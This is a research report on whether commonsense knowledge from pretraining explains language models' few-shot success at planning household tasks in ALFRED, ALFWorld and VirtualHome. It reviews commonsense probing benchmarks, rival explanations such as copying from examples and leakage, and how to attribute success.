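# Does commonsense knowledge in pretrained language models explain few-shot success at planning household tasks?

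## The question and what would count as an answer

Embodied task planning means choosing the steps an agent with a real or simulated body will take to carry out an instruction. A household robot told to "put a heated egg in the sink" has to find an egg, warm it and carry it to the sink, though the instruction doesn't mention a fridge or a microwave. Around 2020, researchers still trained such systems on thousands of instructions paired with correct solutions. They then found that a pretrained language model, a network trained to predict text in a large general corpus, could write usable plans when given only a handful of such pairs. The usual explanation is that the model had already learned commonsense knowledge from the corpus, including what most adults know about where people keep things, what those things are for and which steps must come before others.

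In *Visually-Grounded Planning without Vision*, Jansen (2020) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 1% of the usual data and wrote that some of its success "may be due to an existing knowledge of similar common everyday tasks". Song, Sadler and colleagues (2022) were more confident in *LLM-Planner*. Their system came close to fully trained systems with under 0.5% of the training pairs, and they credited the model's commonsense knowledge, such as the fact that food is often in a fridge, with making its plans plausible. Neither paper's main experiments separate household knowledge from everything else a language model learns in training.

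### One instruction, followed to the end

The language model turns the instruction into a high-level plan, a list of subgoals that leaves out the movements. *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention* (2025) writes the heating part as "Navigation microwave, OpenObject microwave, PutObject egg microwave", followed by steps to close the door and switch the microwave on. A full plan would begin with finding the egg and picking it up, and end with taking it out of the microwave, going to the sink and putting it down.

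A low-level controller then turns each subgoal into movements and object interactions. In ALFRED, one of the simulated test beds described below, the agent has thirteen actions: five move its body or camera, seven handle objects (pick up, put, open, close, switch on, switch off, slice), and one ends the attempt. The subgoal "go to the microwave" may therefore become a dozen turns and forward steps. For every handling action, the agent must also mark the pixels of the target object in its camera view.

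Song and colleagues give a formal reason for treating the two stages separately. Let I be the instruction, H the high-level plan, L the low-level actions and E the environment. Once the plan is fixed, the instruction has no further influence on the movements:

P(L | I, H, E) = P(L | H, E)

The language model's household knowledge can affect the task only through the plan it writes, including any revised plan it produces midway.

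At the end, the simulator checks the state of the room. The task succeeds if a heated egg is in the sink, and an agent that delivers a cold one earns only partial credit. Success rate, the share of tasks fully completed, depends on the controller as well as the planner, because ALFRED ends an attempt after 1,000 steps or more than ten failed actions. A good plan can therefore fail because the agent keeps running into a wall. Planning accuracy excludes the controller by comparing the plan with a reference plan, but it requires an exact match. Jansen examined 100 plans that had failed this comparison and found a few that would probably have worked, since they only swapped the order of independent actions or added a harmless step. A third measure, executability, is the share of plans whose steps the simulator accepts, whether or not they achieve anything.

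### Three simulated households

*VirtualHome* (Puig, Ra and colleagues, 2018) represents household activities as programs. "Watch TV" becomes five lines: walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit on it, watch the television. Crowd workers described activities in ordinary words, and workers then translated the descriptions into programs or wrote programs for set tasks. This produced 2,821 programs, averaging 11.6 steps. The descriptions tended to omit steps that any listener would fill in, such as sitting down before watching television from the sofa. The programs were supposed to restore such steps, but when other workers checked 100 of them, they rated 28% as missing minor steps and 8% as missing crucial ones. This counts slightly against the commonsense explanation, since language models learn from text by people who also leave out obvious steps.

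ALFRED, by Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ALFRED*, adds vision. The agent sees 120 simulated rooms through its own camera and needs about 50 actions for a typical task. There are seven task types, and *AgentSpec* (2026), a study of what the software around a model contributes, has an example of each:

- place a bat on the bed;
- put two pillows on the sofa;
- put a heated apple in the fridge;
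- cool bread and place it on the countertop;
- clean a mug and place it on the coffee machine;
- examine a pencil under a desk lamp;
- place a box containing keys on a chair.

The training set contains 21,023 instructions, each paired with a demonstration. The models that Shridhar and colleagues trained completed fewer than 5% of the test tasks, while people steering the same agent by keyboard and mouse completed 91% of a sample of test tasks in unfamiliar rooms.

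ALFRED's designers built some commonsense into the rooms. For example, a fork can start inside a drawer but an apple cannot. However, Jansen's planner often put used cutlery in the fridge or the microwave, which it had learned from the training demonstrations, and 15% of its errors involved disagreement over where to leave cutlery. A planner with good commonsense about where cutlery belongs would therefore lose marks on such tasks.

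ALFWorld (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is the text version of ALFRED. It keeps six of the seven task types, with 3,553 training tasks and 134 test tasks in unseen rooms. The agent reads a description of the room and types commands such as "go to fridge 1". Templates generate the instructions ("put a hot {object} in {place}"), and the single command "heat" replaces opening, loading and starting the microwave. Much of the remaining difficulty is finding the object. Researchers still use ALFWorld in 2026, with far stronger models than the ones that made it popular.

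### Knowledge in the model, information in the examples

Pretraining is the long first stage in which the network learns to predict general text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on material for one task, changing its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, says that fine-tuning typically requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. The paper's alternative is in-context learning, in which the user puts worked examples in the prompt and the model continues the text without changing its weights. In this report, "few-shot" means using between one and about a hundred worked examples, either in the prompt or in a small round of fine-tuning.

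The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes in-context learning, the use of examples in a prompt, as a way of activating knowledge from pretraining. This would suit the commonsense explanation well. Brown and colleagues were more careful, leaving open in a footnote whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern it has seen before.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, turned this doubt into two definitions. In task recognition, the examples only tell the model which familiar task to perform. In task learning, the model takes from them a mapping it did not have. Write the examples as inputs x₁ to x_K with outputs y₁ to y_K. Under pure task recognition the pairing carries no information, and the prediction y for a new input x is the same as if the model had seen a pile of inputs and a separate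 pile of outputs:

P(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = P(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

A model can recognize the task from a prompt of film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", even if half the marks are wrong. With random labels, it can therefore use only task recognition. If arbitrary symbols consistently replace the two words, the model has to rely on task learning instead.

The same idea applies to kitchen tasks. Suppose the prompt pairs the egg instruction with a plan for washing a mug, and the mug instruction with a plan for the egg. If the model still plans a new task correctly, it was using the examples to identify the notation and the general kind of job. If its plans fail, it needed the correct match between instruction and plan. This division is not entirely clean because, as Pan and colleagues concede, a model that seems to learn a new mapping may be translating it back into concepts from pretraining.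 *ICLWorld* (2026) instead uses arbitrary rules that common sense cannot supply.

### Four kinds of household commonsense

Papers most often cite commonsense knowledge about where objects are found. *Core Challenges in Embodied Vision-Language Planning* (Francis, Kitamura and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example, that food is often in the fridge. This knowledge helps because the agent cannot see the whole house at the start, so a good guess saves it from searching thirteen cabinets. In an ALFWorld transcript in *ARLArena* (2026), a model told to put a cool egg in the microwave writes that eggs are typically in the fridge but that this one might be on a surface, then goes to the fridge first.

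Commonsense knowledge also includes how objects can be used. Shridhar and colleagues note in the ALFWorld paper that a sink is good for washing an apple and a refrigerator is not. *Few-shot Subgoal Planning with Language Models* (Logeswaran, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that an apple can be sliced but a table cannot.

Preconditions are easy to confuse with the order of steps. A precondition is something without which an action fails, such as having a knife in hand before slicing a potato, or an open door before putting an egg in the microwave. The ALFWorld paper lists washing an apple before slicing it as a precondition, but an agent can slice the apple first. That order is just a worse way to wash an apple. Order and preconditions affect different measurements. Executability drops when a plan ignores preconditions, but a plan that carries the egg to the sink and never heats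 it can still be fully executable.

Simulators also have preconditions that differ from those in real homes. *O3D* (2023) includes a tip for ALFWorld against opening the microwave before heating something in it, because the "heat" command handles the door. A person relying on experience with real microwaves would open the door first. Knowledge of this sort has to come from the prompt or from trial and error, so a rise in success after a few examples may reflect only that the model has learned the simulator's rules.

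### Rival explanations of few-shot success

If stored commonsense explains the success, the model should fill in correct steps that neither the instruction nor the examples mention, and it should do worse in a house where the usual facts are false. At least five other explanations also fit the observation that the model succeeds with only a few examples. They can be true together, and several probably are.

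Language understanding alone may explain a good part of the few-shot success. The instruction "Put a heated egg in the sink" names the object, the change it must undergo and the destination. Jansen treated planning as translation from English into commands, and Logeswaran and colleagues treated it as a kind of parsing. Jansen's error counts fit this view, since the wrong object appeared in only 4% of the faulty plans and the wrong location in 45%. Instructions usually name the object but often omit its location. To separate language understanding from commonsense, an experimenter can score the parts of the plan that the instruction states separately from the parts the planner has to infer. A stricter test would keep the English just as easy but change the facts, for example by having the household keep its eggs in the bathroom.

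Copying is hard to rule out because the examples in a prompt often closely resemble the test task. Sometimes this is by design. Song and colleagues had their system retrieve the most similar examples available, so a request to cook a potato would bring up a plan for cooking an egg. Models also repeat words from the prompt that don't fit the task. Logeswaran and colleagues asked a model to plan "Place a martini glass with a fork on it on the table". When the worked examples included sinks, the model preferred a plan that ended in the sink (log-probability −2.4) to one that ended on the table (−4.3). When they removed every example that mentioned a sink, the model preferred the table (−9.1) to the sink (−13.7). An experiment could separate copying from commonsense by choosing examples at random, or from other task types with other objects, so that they still show the notation but don't resemble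 the test task. Success based on commonsense should persist under these conditions, while success based on copying should disappear.

Pretraining may also help in ways unrelated to household knowledge. Training on a large amount of text gives a network practice at continuing lists, tracking what a sentence refers to and picking up a pattern from two instances. Brown and colleagues showed that GPT-3 improved with examples at removing stray symbols from words, a task where household knowledge doesn't help. Comparing a pretrained network with an untrained one therefore can't separate the two kinds of benefit, because the untrained network lacks both. A better experiment would keep the pretrained model and replace the names of objects and actions with meaningless ones. This preserves the logical structure of the task but prevents the model from applying household facts associated with the original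 names. Another experiment would compare models pretrained on similarly varied texts, with and without domestic content, though this would be very expensive at full scale.

Few-shot success could also come from leakage, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in the training text. All three test beds have been public for years, and later papers reprint their instructions, plans and whole transcripts. Brown and colleagues checked their test sets for overlap with GPT-3's training text, and either withheld or marked the results they thought the overlap might have inflated. Outsiders without the training text can't run that check, but they can write new tasks after the model's training cutoff, or rearrange old ones so that the remembered solution is wrong. A model with general knowledge of kitchens should do about as well in a new kitchen as in an old one.

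Finally, some of the success may come from the surrounding system. Logeswaran and colleagues restricted the model's output to valid subgoals, which makes some kinds of nonsense impossible. The ALFWorld prompt in *ARLArena* lists every command available at that moment, so a model that decides to go to the fridge can pick "go to fridge 1" from the list. The planner prompt in *SGG-ReflAct* (2026) tells the model to find the object, then heat, clean or cool it, and only then place it. Because the prompt supplies the order of steps, one of the four kinds of commonsense, a correct order in the plan is no longer evidence that the model already knew it. An ablation can measure what each component contributes by removing the restrictions, the command list or the hints one at a time. Putting a much weaker model, or a random chooser, into the same system also helps show how much of the success comes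 from the system.

### Why "how much" may have no single answer

Even if someone ran all these experiments flawlessly, it would still be unclear what percentage of the success to credit to prior knowledge. The success rates below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Invented success rates | No worked examples | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| No prior household knowledge | 0% | 0% |
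| Prior household knowledge | 10% | 40% |

With both prior knowledge and examples, the model reaches a 40% success rate. It has a little success with prior knowledge alone, perhaps because its plans are sensible but repeatedly use commands the simulator rejects. It has none with examples alone, since a few plans cannot teach it everything about a household.

The prior's share of the 40 points depends on whether it is added before or after the examples. If the prior is added first, success rises from 0 to 10 and the examples then add the other 30, so the prior's share is 10/40, or 25%. If the examples are added first, success stays at 0 until the prior is added and raises it to 40, so the prior's share is 100%. Both calculations are correct. They differ because 30 of the 40 points appear only when both ingredients are present (40 − 10 − 0 + 0 = 30), and those points are credited to whichever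 ingredient is added second. If that interaction were zero, the two shares would be equal.

One can average over the two orders. The prior then gets (10 + 40)/2 = 25 points, or 62.5% of the total, and the examples get (30 + 0)/2 = 15 points, or 37.5%. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. It makes the shares add up to the total by splitting the 30 joint points equally.

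This split is a bookkeeping convention. It does not mean that commonsense solved 62.5% of the successful tasks and the examples solved the rest, since most of the successes in this invented case needed both. It also doesn't predict the effect of removing either one, which is a loss of all 40 points for the prior and 30 for the examples. The split also changes with the number of examples. If twenty thousand examples could teach a network with no household knowledge to reach 35%, the prior would look far less important, even though the model's knowledge of eggs would be unchanged. With six possible contributors instead of two, each either present or absent, there would be 64 conditions to test and 720 orders to average over.

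The top row of the table is difficult to fill in because nobody has a language model that lacks household knowledge but is otherwise identical. Experimenters use substitutes, such as an untrained network, a smaller model, or a good model given scrambled names, and each removes something different. Published results also start from different parts of the table. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022) started near the bottom left, with untuned models and at most a sample task in the prompt, and measured how good the plans were. Song and colleagues started near the top right, with older planners that had the same hundred examples and could barely complete a task, and asked what a language model added. In the invented table, prior knowledge adds 10 points in the first comparison and 40 in the second.

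## Testing models for commonsense without fine-tuning

The commonsense explanation depends on a language model having everyday knowledge before anyone trains it on household tasks. Researchers check this by questioning a pretrained model without changing its weights. If they fine-tuned it on commonsense questions first, they couldn't separate what it had learned in pretraining from what the fine-tuning had added.

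### Filling in a missing word

The simplest test is to remove a word from a true sentence and see what the model puts in its place. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) applied this test to 11,458 facts from ConceptNet, a crowd-sourced database of everyday knowledge. The model ranked about 21,000 words for each gap, and its answer counted as correct only if the top-ranked word was the missing one. BERT-large, a Google model trained to fill gaps in text, got 19.2% right. Always guessing the most common answer for that kind of fact would have got 4.8%.

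The scoring was harsh because it marked plausible answers wrong if they didn't match the database. For "A pond is for ___", the database's answer was "fish", and BERT's first three guesses were "swimming", "fishing" and "bathing". For "Typing requires ___", the database's answer was "speed", and BERT's first guess was "patience". Petroni and colleagues also found that rephrasing a sentence could raise or lower a model's score, so they treated their results as a lower bound on what the models knew.

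However, a correct guess may only reflect which words tend to appear together. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) tested for this by adding "not" to the sentence or putting a misleading word such as "Talk?" in front of it. According to *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this work, BERT's accuracy fell steeply when researchers added negations or irrelevant statements. If a model completes both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", it has linked the two words without learning much about birds.

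Feldman, Davison and Rush (2019), in *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models*, used BERT to score whole facts instead. They turned an entry such as "ferret, at location, pet store" into a sentence and measured how much mentioning the ferret raised the probability BERT gave to "pet store". On 2,400 true and false statements, this method scored 78.8 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed facts and false alarms, while the best system trained on ConceptNet scored 89.2. The BERT method did better on candidate facts from Wikipedia, where human raters gave its 100 top-ranked facts an average of 3.00 out of 4, against 2.61 for the best trained system. This suggests that pretraining had given BERT some everyday knowledge that wasn't specific to one database.

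### Scoring answers by their probability

Most later tests are multiple choice, and the model doesn't have to write anything. The experimenter attaches each answer to the question in turn and scores that answer by the probabilities the model assigns to its words. The answer with the best score counts as the model's choice.

Suppose the question is "To heat a cold egg, put it in the ..." and the answers are "fridge" and "hot water". The probabilities here are invented.

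| | "fridge" | "hot water" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after the question | 0.05 | 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04 |
| Average log-probability after the question | −3.00 | −1.61 |
| Probability without the question | 0.01 | 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002 |
| Average log-probability without the question | −4.61 | −3.11 |
| Increase in probability due to the question | 5 times | 20 times |

If the experimenter simply compares probabilities, the fridge wins. This is partly because "hot water" has two words, and each extra word lowers the total. A common remedy is to average over the length of the answer. For a question x and an answer y made of n tokens (words or pieces of words), the score is

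s(y | x) = (1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Log-probabilities are negative, so a value closer to zero means a likelier answer. "Hot water" now has the highest score, but it also has the highest score when the experimenter deletes the question. "Water" is easy to predict after "hot", which raises the answer's average log-probability regardless of the question. The correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the model knows how to heat an egg.

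Another score, pointwise mutual information, measures how much the question changed the answer's probability:

PMI(x, y) = log [p(y | x) / p(y)]

In the example, the question makes "fridge" five times more likely and "hot water" twenty times more likely, so "hot water" gets the higher score. Feldman and colleagues used a weighted version of this score for their ferret example.

### Gopher on four commonsense tests

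Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, put these controls to use on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, or weights. They also tested five smaller models with the same training text, the smallest of which had 44 million parameters. Gopher's developers had removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test questions, which makes leakage less likely. The four tests were:

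- HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a short description, such as one of a dog trying to avoid a bath;
- WinoGrande, which asks what a word refers to, such as whether the trophy or the suitcase is too big when one won't fit in the other;
- Social IQa, which asks about people's feelings and motives, such as how someone feels after forgetting the food for a camping trip;
- PIQA, which asks how to do everyday physical jobs, such as separating egg yolks.

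The table gives Gopher's accuracy in percent, beside the human levels that Hoffmann and colleagues took from earlier work.

| Test | Random guessing | Gopher, answers only | Gopher, with question | Gopher, with 64 worked examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 57.0 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 95 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 50.8 | 71.1 | 74.6 | 94 |
| Social IQa | 33 | 36.3 | 50.2 | 57.5 | 84 |
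| PIQA | 50 | 73.2 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 95 |

Of the four benchmarks, PIQA is the closest to household work. Gopher scored 80.5% on it, but this is weaker evidence of physical commonsense than it appears, because Gopher scored 73.2% when shown only the answer choices. Seeing the question added only 7.3 points. Much of the gain from model size also didn't depend on the question. From the smallest model to Gopher, scores rose by 17.9 points with the question and 13.0 points without it.

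Part of the answers-only score can reflect commonsense knowledge rather than trickery. If one answer describes a sensible thing to do with a milk bottle and the other an absurd one, choosing the sensible one takes some knowledge of milk bottles. But the score is not evidence that the model connected the method to the goal, which a planner has to do.

These results bear on early planning experiments such as Jansen's, which used GPT-2, a model whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. The model closest to that size in this comparison scored 74.4% on PIQA with the question and 68.4% without it. A model of that size may have known where eggs go, but a six-point gain from seeing the question is weak evidence that its plans came from commonsense.

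Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to match people, by fitting a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of the number of parameters and extending it. The line reached the human level at 1.4 trillion parameters for HellaSwag, 102 trillion for PIQA, more than 2,000 trillion for WinoGrande and over a million trillion for Social IQa. The estimate assumed that only size would change, but developers have since changed much else.

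Worked examples helped less than one might expect from the planning results. Hoffmann and colleagues put 1, 10 or 64 solved questions in the prompt and repeated each test five to ten times with different examples. A single example sometimes lowered the score. Using 64 examples added 0.2 points on HellaSwag and 1.0 on PIQA, but 7.3 on Social IQa. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the larger gain to Social IQa's unnatural wording, which the examples helped the model get used to. If that is right, worked examples mostly show a model what kind of answer to give. They would do more in a planning prompt, where the model has to learn a whole set of commands, but these results offer little evidence that examples supply missing commonsense.

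Supplying facts directly didn't help much either. When Hoffmann and colleagues added entries from three sources of commonsense facts to Social IQa questions, the changes in the five smaller models' scores ranged from a 2.4-point drop to a 0.6-point gain. The added facts may have been the wrong ones, or the models may have failed to use them.

Finally, the scores depended heavily on the scoring rule and prompt format, which have nothing to do with commonsense. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the worst combination gave 62.5% on PIQA and the best gave 78.7%. On HellaSwag the range was 50.8% to 70.5%. These gaps are larger than many of the differences between models that papers present as progress in commonsense.

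### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Models can often choose the right answer without seeing the question, partly because the questions are badly made. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation set, and compared a sample of its judgements with people's. It flagged implausible wrong answers in 85.1% of the questions. One such answer recommends car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". When they removed the question text and left only the answers, about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same, including many wrong ones. They doubt that leakage is the main cause, because memorised answers would mostly be right.

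They then ran a similar check on other tests with Gemma 3 12B, a Google model. Without the question, its accuracy on PIQA fell from 86.4% to 77.1%. Accuracy fell to chance only on WinoGrande, where the model had scored just 58.9% with the question.

*Global PIQA* (2025) covers 141 language varieties. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote everyday questions for it in their own languages, and most did so without help from a language model. One part has 100 questions per language, many about local food, tools and customs. Another has 103 four-choice questions about objects, space and time, which the researchers translated from English. The closed systems tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, and some of the closed systems averaged over 90% on both parts.

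Size alone can't explain the improvement since Gopher. Gemma 4 31B has about a ninth of Gopher's parameters and averaged 91.0% on the translated questions in languages with plenty of text. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the questions differ and the newer models were further trained to follow instructions. The closed systems also reasoned before answering. High scores in 2026 therefore show that a finished model has the knowledge, but they are weaker evidence that the knowledge came from pretraining.

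Scores also differ widely between languages. In Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, the best model scored 33% on the translated questions, compared with 25% for guessing. In Lingala, the best score was 92% on the translated questions but 72% on the local ones, which suggests that the models could process the language but lacked some of its speakers' everyday knowledge. This comparison is rough because the local questions vary in difficulty. Still, a household planner that works well in an American kitchen may have much less knowledge of kitchens elsewhere.

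Models can sometimes answer even these carefully written questions without seeing them. In Chizhov and colleagues' check of the English local questions, Gemma 3 12B scored 84.6% with the question and 79.7% without it.

SimpleBench keeps its questions private to guard against leakage. It has 213 questions about space, time and social situations, with six options each and some deliberate tricks, according to the *SimpleBench* page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In 2024, SimpleBench reported that leading models scored below 50%. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* later put Anthropic's Claude Fable at 81.9%, just under the human average of 83.7%. Claude Fable 5.1 has since passed that average with 86.6%, according to the website Tabbit. The human average comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, so it could easily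 be several points too high or too low. The fairest reading is that the best models now do about as well as people on this test.

### Knowing a fact and using it

Early in 2026, a question spread online about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away when you want to wash your car. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to a Mastodon user who tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. These systems very likely encoded the fact that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there.

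Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 such questions. Each asks for help with something impossible and includes numbers that suggest a calculation. In one kind, the tool lacks a property the job requires, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water. Other kinds involve the wrong surroundings, such as lighting a lighter 50 metres underwater, or impossible biology, such as cooking raw food in the stomach.

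Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the twelve models, but it spotted the problem and declined the task in only 54.8% of cases. Eight of the twelve did so in less than 30% of cases. On missing properties, the category most like a planner's preconditions, GPT-5.5 led with 52.8%, while Opus 4.7 scored 30.3%. These figures don't measure how often the models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong model had failed and rewrote easy ones to hide the problem better.

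To find out whether the models lacked the knowledge, Wu and colleagues went back to cases in which four of them had noticed the problem and helped anyway. When asked about the underlying fact without the original task, all four models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the task had suppressed knowledge the models already had.

Wu and colleagues' retest supports that conclusion only for problems the models had identified. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the problem but complied anyway in 13.2% of all cases, and it complied without mentioning the problem in 41.1%. The retest didn't include separate questions about the relevant facts for the 41.1%, so some of those cases may reflect missing knowledge.

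A short instruction to check first whether the task was feasible made both models tested with it more likely to avoid the traps. This makes planning experiments harder to interpret, because a hint in the prompt can raise success by getting the model to use knowledge it already has, and a worked example might do the same.

### From answering questions to planning

These tests cover the four kinds of household commonsense very unevenly. They cover the uses of objects most, mainly in PIQA and *Global PIQA*. HellaSwag partly tests the order of events through questions about what happens next, and *Global PIQA* includes some questions about time. Preconditions appear in a small part of ConceptNet, and SaliTrap tests them more directly.

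Knowledge of where people keep things is the least tested kind here, although planning papers cite it most. Only the ConceptNet sentences have a category for it, so a high PIQA score is weak evidence about whether a model would look for an egg in the fridge. Petroni and colleagues' example from the ConceptNet category is about where you would find an overflow. BERT ranked the expected answer, "drain", fifth, behind "sewer", "canal", "toilet" and "stream".

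Planning also requires a model to recall facts without being shown them. A multiple-choice question mentions the relevant fact in one of its answers, so the model only has to prefer that answer. By contrast, the instruction "put a heated egg in the sink" doesn't mention the microwave door, so the planner has to account for it while keeping track of the rest of the task. SaliTrap shows that even strong models can overlook a requirement under those conditions.

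To write a correct plan, a model must also get many steps right in a row. Plans in VirtualHome average about twelve steps. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete a twelve-step plan without a mistake in only 54% of attempts (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). At 99% per step, it will do so in 89%. Real errors aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a model could score in the nineties on commonsense questions and still write faulty plans about half the time.

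In other ways planning is easier than these tests. It doesn't require knowing how someone feels after forgetting the food for a camping trip. If the simulator rejects a step, such as using a closed microwave, the model may get another chance, and some systems give it a list of valid commands to choose from. A model with patchy commonsense could succeed with this help. To see what the model's knowledge contributes, an experimenter would have to ask it for the whole list of steps and give it little or no help with the format.

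## Household plans from untrained models in VirtualHome

*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022) tested whether pretrained models could write complete household plans without fine-tuning. The models received only the name of a task, such as "Brush teeth", and had to supply every step. This makes language understanding alone a weaker explanation for success, because the name doesn't mention the bathroom or the tap.

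The task names came from VirtualHome, whose programs cover 292 tasks. The researchers picked 88 at random for testing and kept the other 204, with their human-written plans, as a pool of worked examples. The models included versions of GPT-2, GPT-3 and Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code.

### From free text to allowed actions

In the plain method, the prompt contains one worked example followed by the name of the new task, and the model continues the text. One of the examples was "Read book": walk to the home office, walk to the novel, find it, grab it, find a chair, sit on it, read the novel.

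Plans written this way often fail because of their wording. VirtualHome accepts 42 kinds of action, combined with objects it recognises. It rejects "I first walk to the bedroom" because of the extra words, and "open TV" because the right command is "switch on TV". The researchers therefore built a second method, which translates the plan into allowed actions one step at a time:

1. A small language model, Sentence-RoBERTa, turns each task name into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. The system finds the task in the pool whose name is closest to the new one and puts its plan in the prompt. For "Apply lotion", it chose "Shave".
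2. The planning model writes one or more candidates for the next step in ordinary words.
3. The system compares each candidate with all 47,522 allowed actions and picks the action with the best score.
4. It adds that action to the prompt in place of the model's own words, and the planning model continues from there.

The plan ends when more than half of the candidates are empty or when the best score falls below a set threshold. The score of an allowed action a depends on the candidate â that suits it best:

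score(a) = max over â of [ C(f(â), f(a)) + β · P(â) ]

Here f turns a phrase into a vector, and C is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. P(â) is the average log-probability per token that the planning model assigned to the phrase it generated. The weight β is 0.3.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's most likely phrase is "microwave the milk", with an average log-probability of −0.2. The closest allowed action is "find microwave", with a similarity of 0.55, so its score is 0.55 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = 0.49. A less likely phrase, "get the milk", has an average log-probability of −0.5 but matches "grab milk" with a similarity of 0.85, so its score is 0.85 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.70. The plan therefore continues with "grab milk". The model's first choice lost because of the list of allowed actions, which contains information about the simulator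 that the model didn't have.

### Correct plans that don't run

For each plan, ten crowd workers judged whether the steps could complete the task in any reasonable scenario. Correctness is the average share who answered yes. The researchers averaged executability over seven simulated homes.

| Planner | Judged correct (%) | Executable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 15.81 | 18.66 |
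| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 29.25 | 39.40 |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | 49.44 | 25.87 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 77.86 | 7.79 |
| Codex, 12 billion | 64.87 | 18.07 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, translated | 66.13 | 73.05 |
| Codex, 12 billion, translated | 54.88 | 78.57 |
| GPT-3, 13 billion, fine-tuned | 64.92 | 66.07 |
| People | 70.05 | 100.00 |

The largest GPT-3's score of 77.86% is good evidence that pretraining taught it how people do household tasks. It doesn't show that GPT-3 plans better than people, because the standard errors across raters were 6.4 points for GPT-3 and 5.4 for people, and the human writers had to use VirtualHome's vocabulary, while GPT-3 could write steps outside it, such as "Rinse mouth out with water".

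The raters were probably lenient too. Their instructions told them to go with their first intuition, and the researchers report that they sometimes accepted plans with missing steps, like GPT-2's plan for "Go to sleep", which was only "Go to bed". The smallest GPT-2 mostly produced poor plans, so its 15.81% gives a rough idea of how much credit a poor plan could get.

The simulator rejected 92% of the plans from the largest GPT-3 model. Translating the steps into allowed actions reduced this to 27%, so wording had been a large part of the problem. Most of the remaining failures probably involved unmet preconditions. For example, a plan might say to take milk out of the fridge without opening it first.

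Translation also lowered GPT-3's correctness by almost 12 points. Sentence-RoBERTa handled compound steps such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" poorly, and some plans stopped early because VirtualHome had no suitable action. GPT-3's translated plan for "Brush teeth" uses only allowed actions but leaves out the brushing. Its steps are to find the toothbrush, turn to it, point at it and wash it.

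Fine-tuning on the pool of 204 tasks, by contrast, raised the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3's correctness by about 15 points and its executability by about 40. The model seems to have learned more about writing plans that VirtualHome can execute than about how to do housework.

### What the worked example supplied

Every prompt contained one worked example, although "zero-shot" usually means there are none. The translated method could choose its example from 204. This matters most for the small models, which often repeated the example instead of producing a plan for the new task. Their plans ran more often than the largest GPT-3's because they were copied from a plan written by a person.

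The researchers found that larger models did this much less, but the published sample plans suggest that even the largest GPT-3 relied on the example. Its plan for "Vacuum" is to walk to the home office, walk to the vacuum, find it, grab it, find a chair, sit on the chair and vacuum. This is the "Read book" plan with a vacuum cleaner in place of the novel. For "Walk to room", GPT-3 returned the "Read book" plan unchanged. At least fifteen of its published plans, including the one for turning on the radio, involve sitting on a chair.

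Other plans clearly drew on knowledge from pretraining. For "Give milk to cat", GPT-3's plan was to go to the kitchen, open the fridge, take out the milk, pour it into a bowl and put the bowl on the floor. None of these steps are in a plan for reading a book. The plan follows the usual procedure but leaves out fetching the bowl, a necessary step whose absence a human reader could easily miss.

In an ablation of the translated method, choosing a similar example instead of using a fixed one raised executability from 60.82% to 73.05% for GPT-3 and from 50.86% to 78.57% for Codex. Overlap with human plans rose by only one or two points, to 24.09% for GPT-3 and 24.72% for Codex. Overlap is the length of the longest series of steps that two plans share in the same order, divided by the length of the longer plan. A similar example therefore mainly helped the models write plans that VirtualHome would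 accept. Nobody rated the plans from the ablation, so the effect of choosing a similar example on correctness is unknown.

A plan can be good despite low overlap, since even two human plans for the same task overlapped by at most 48.9%. Adding a written description of how one person had done the task raised Codex's overlap from 24.72% to 32.87%. Part of the missing information was that person's choice of method, which can't be inferred from commonsense knowledge.

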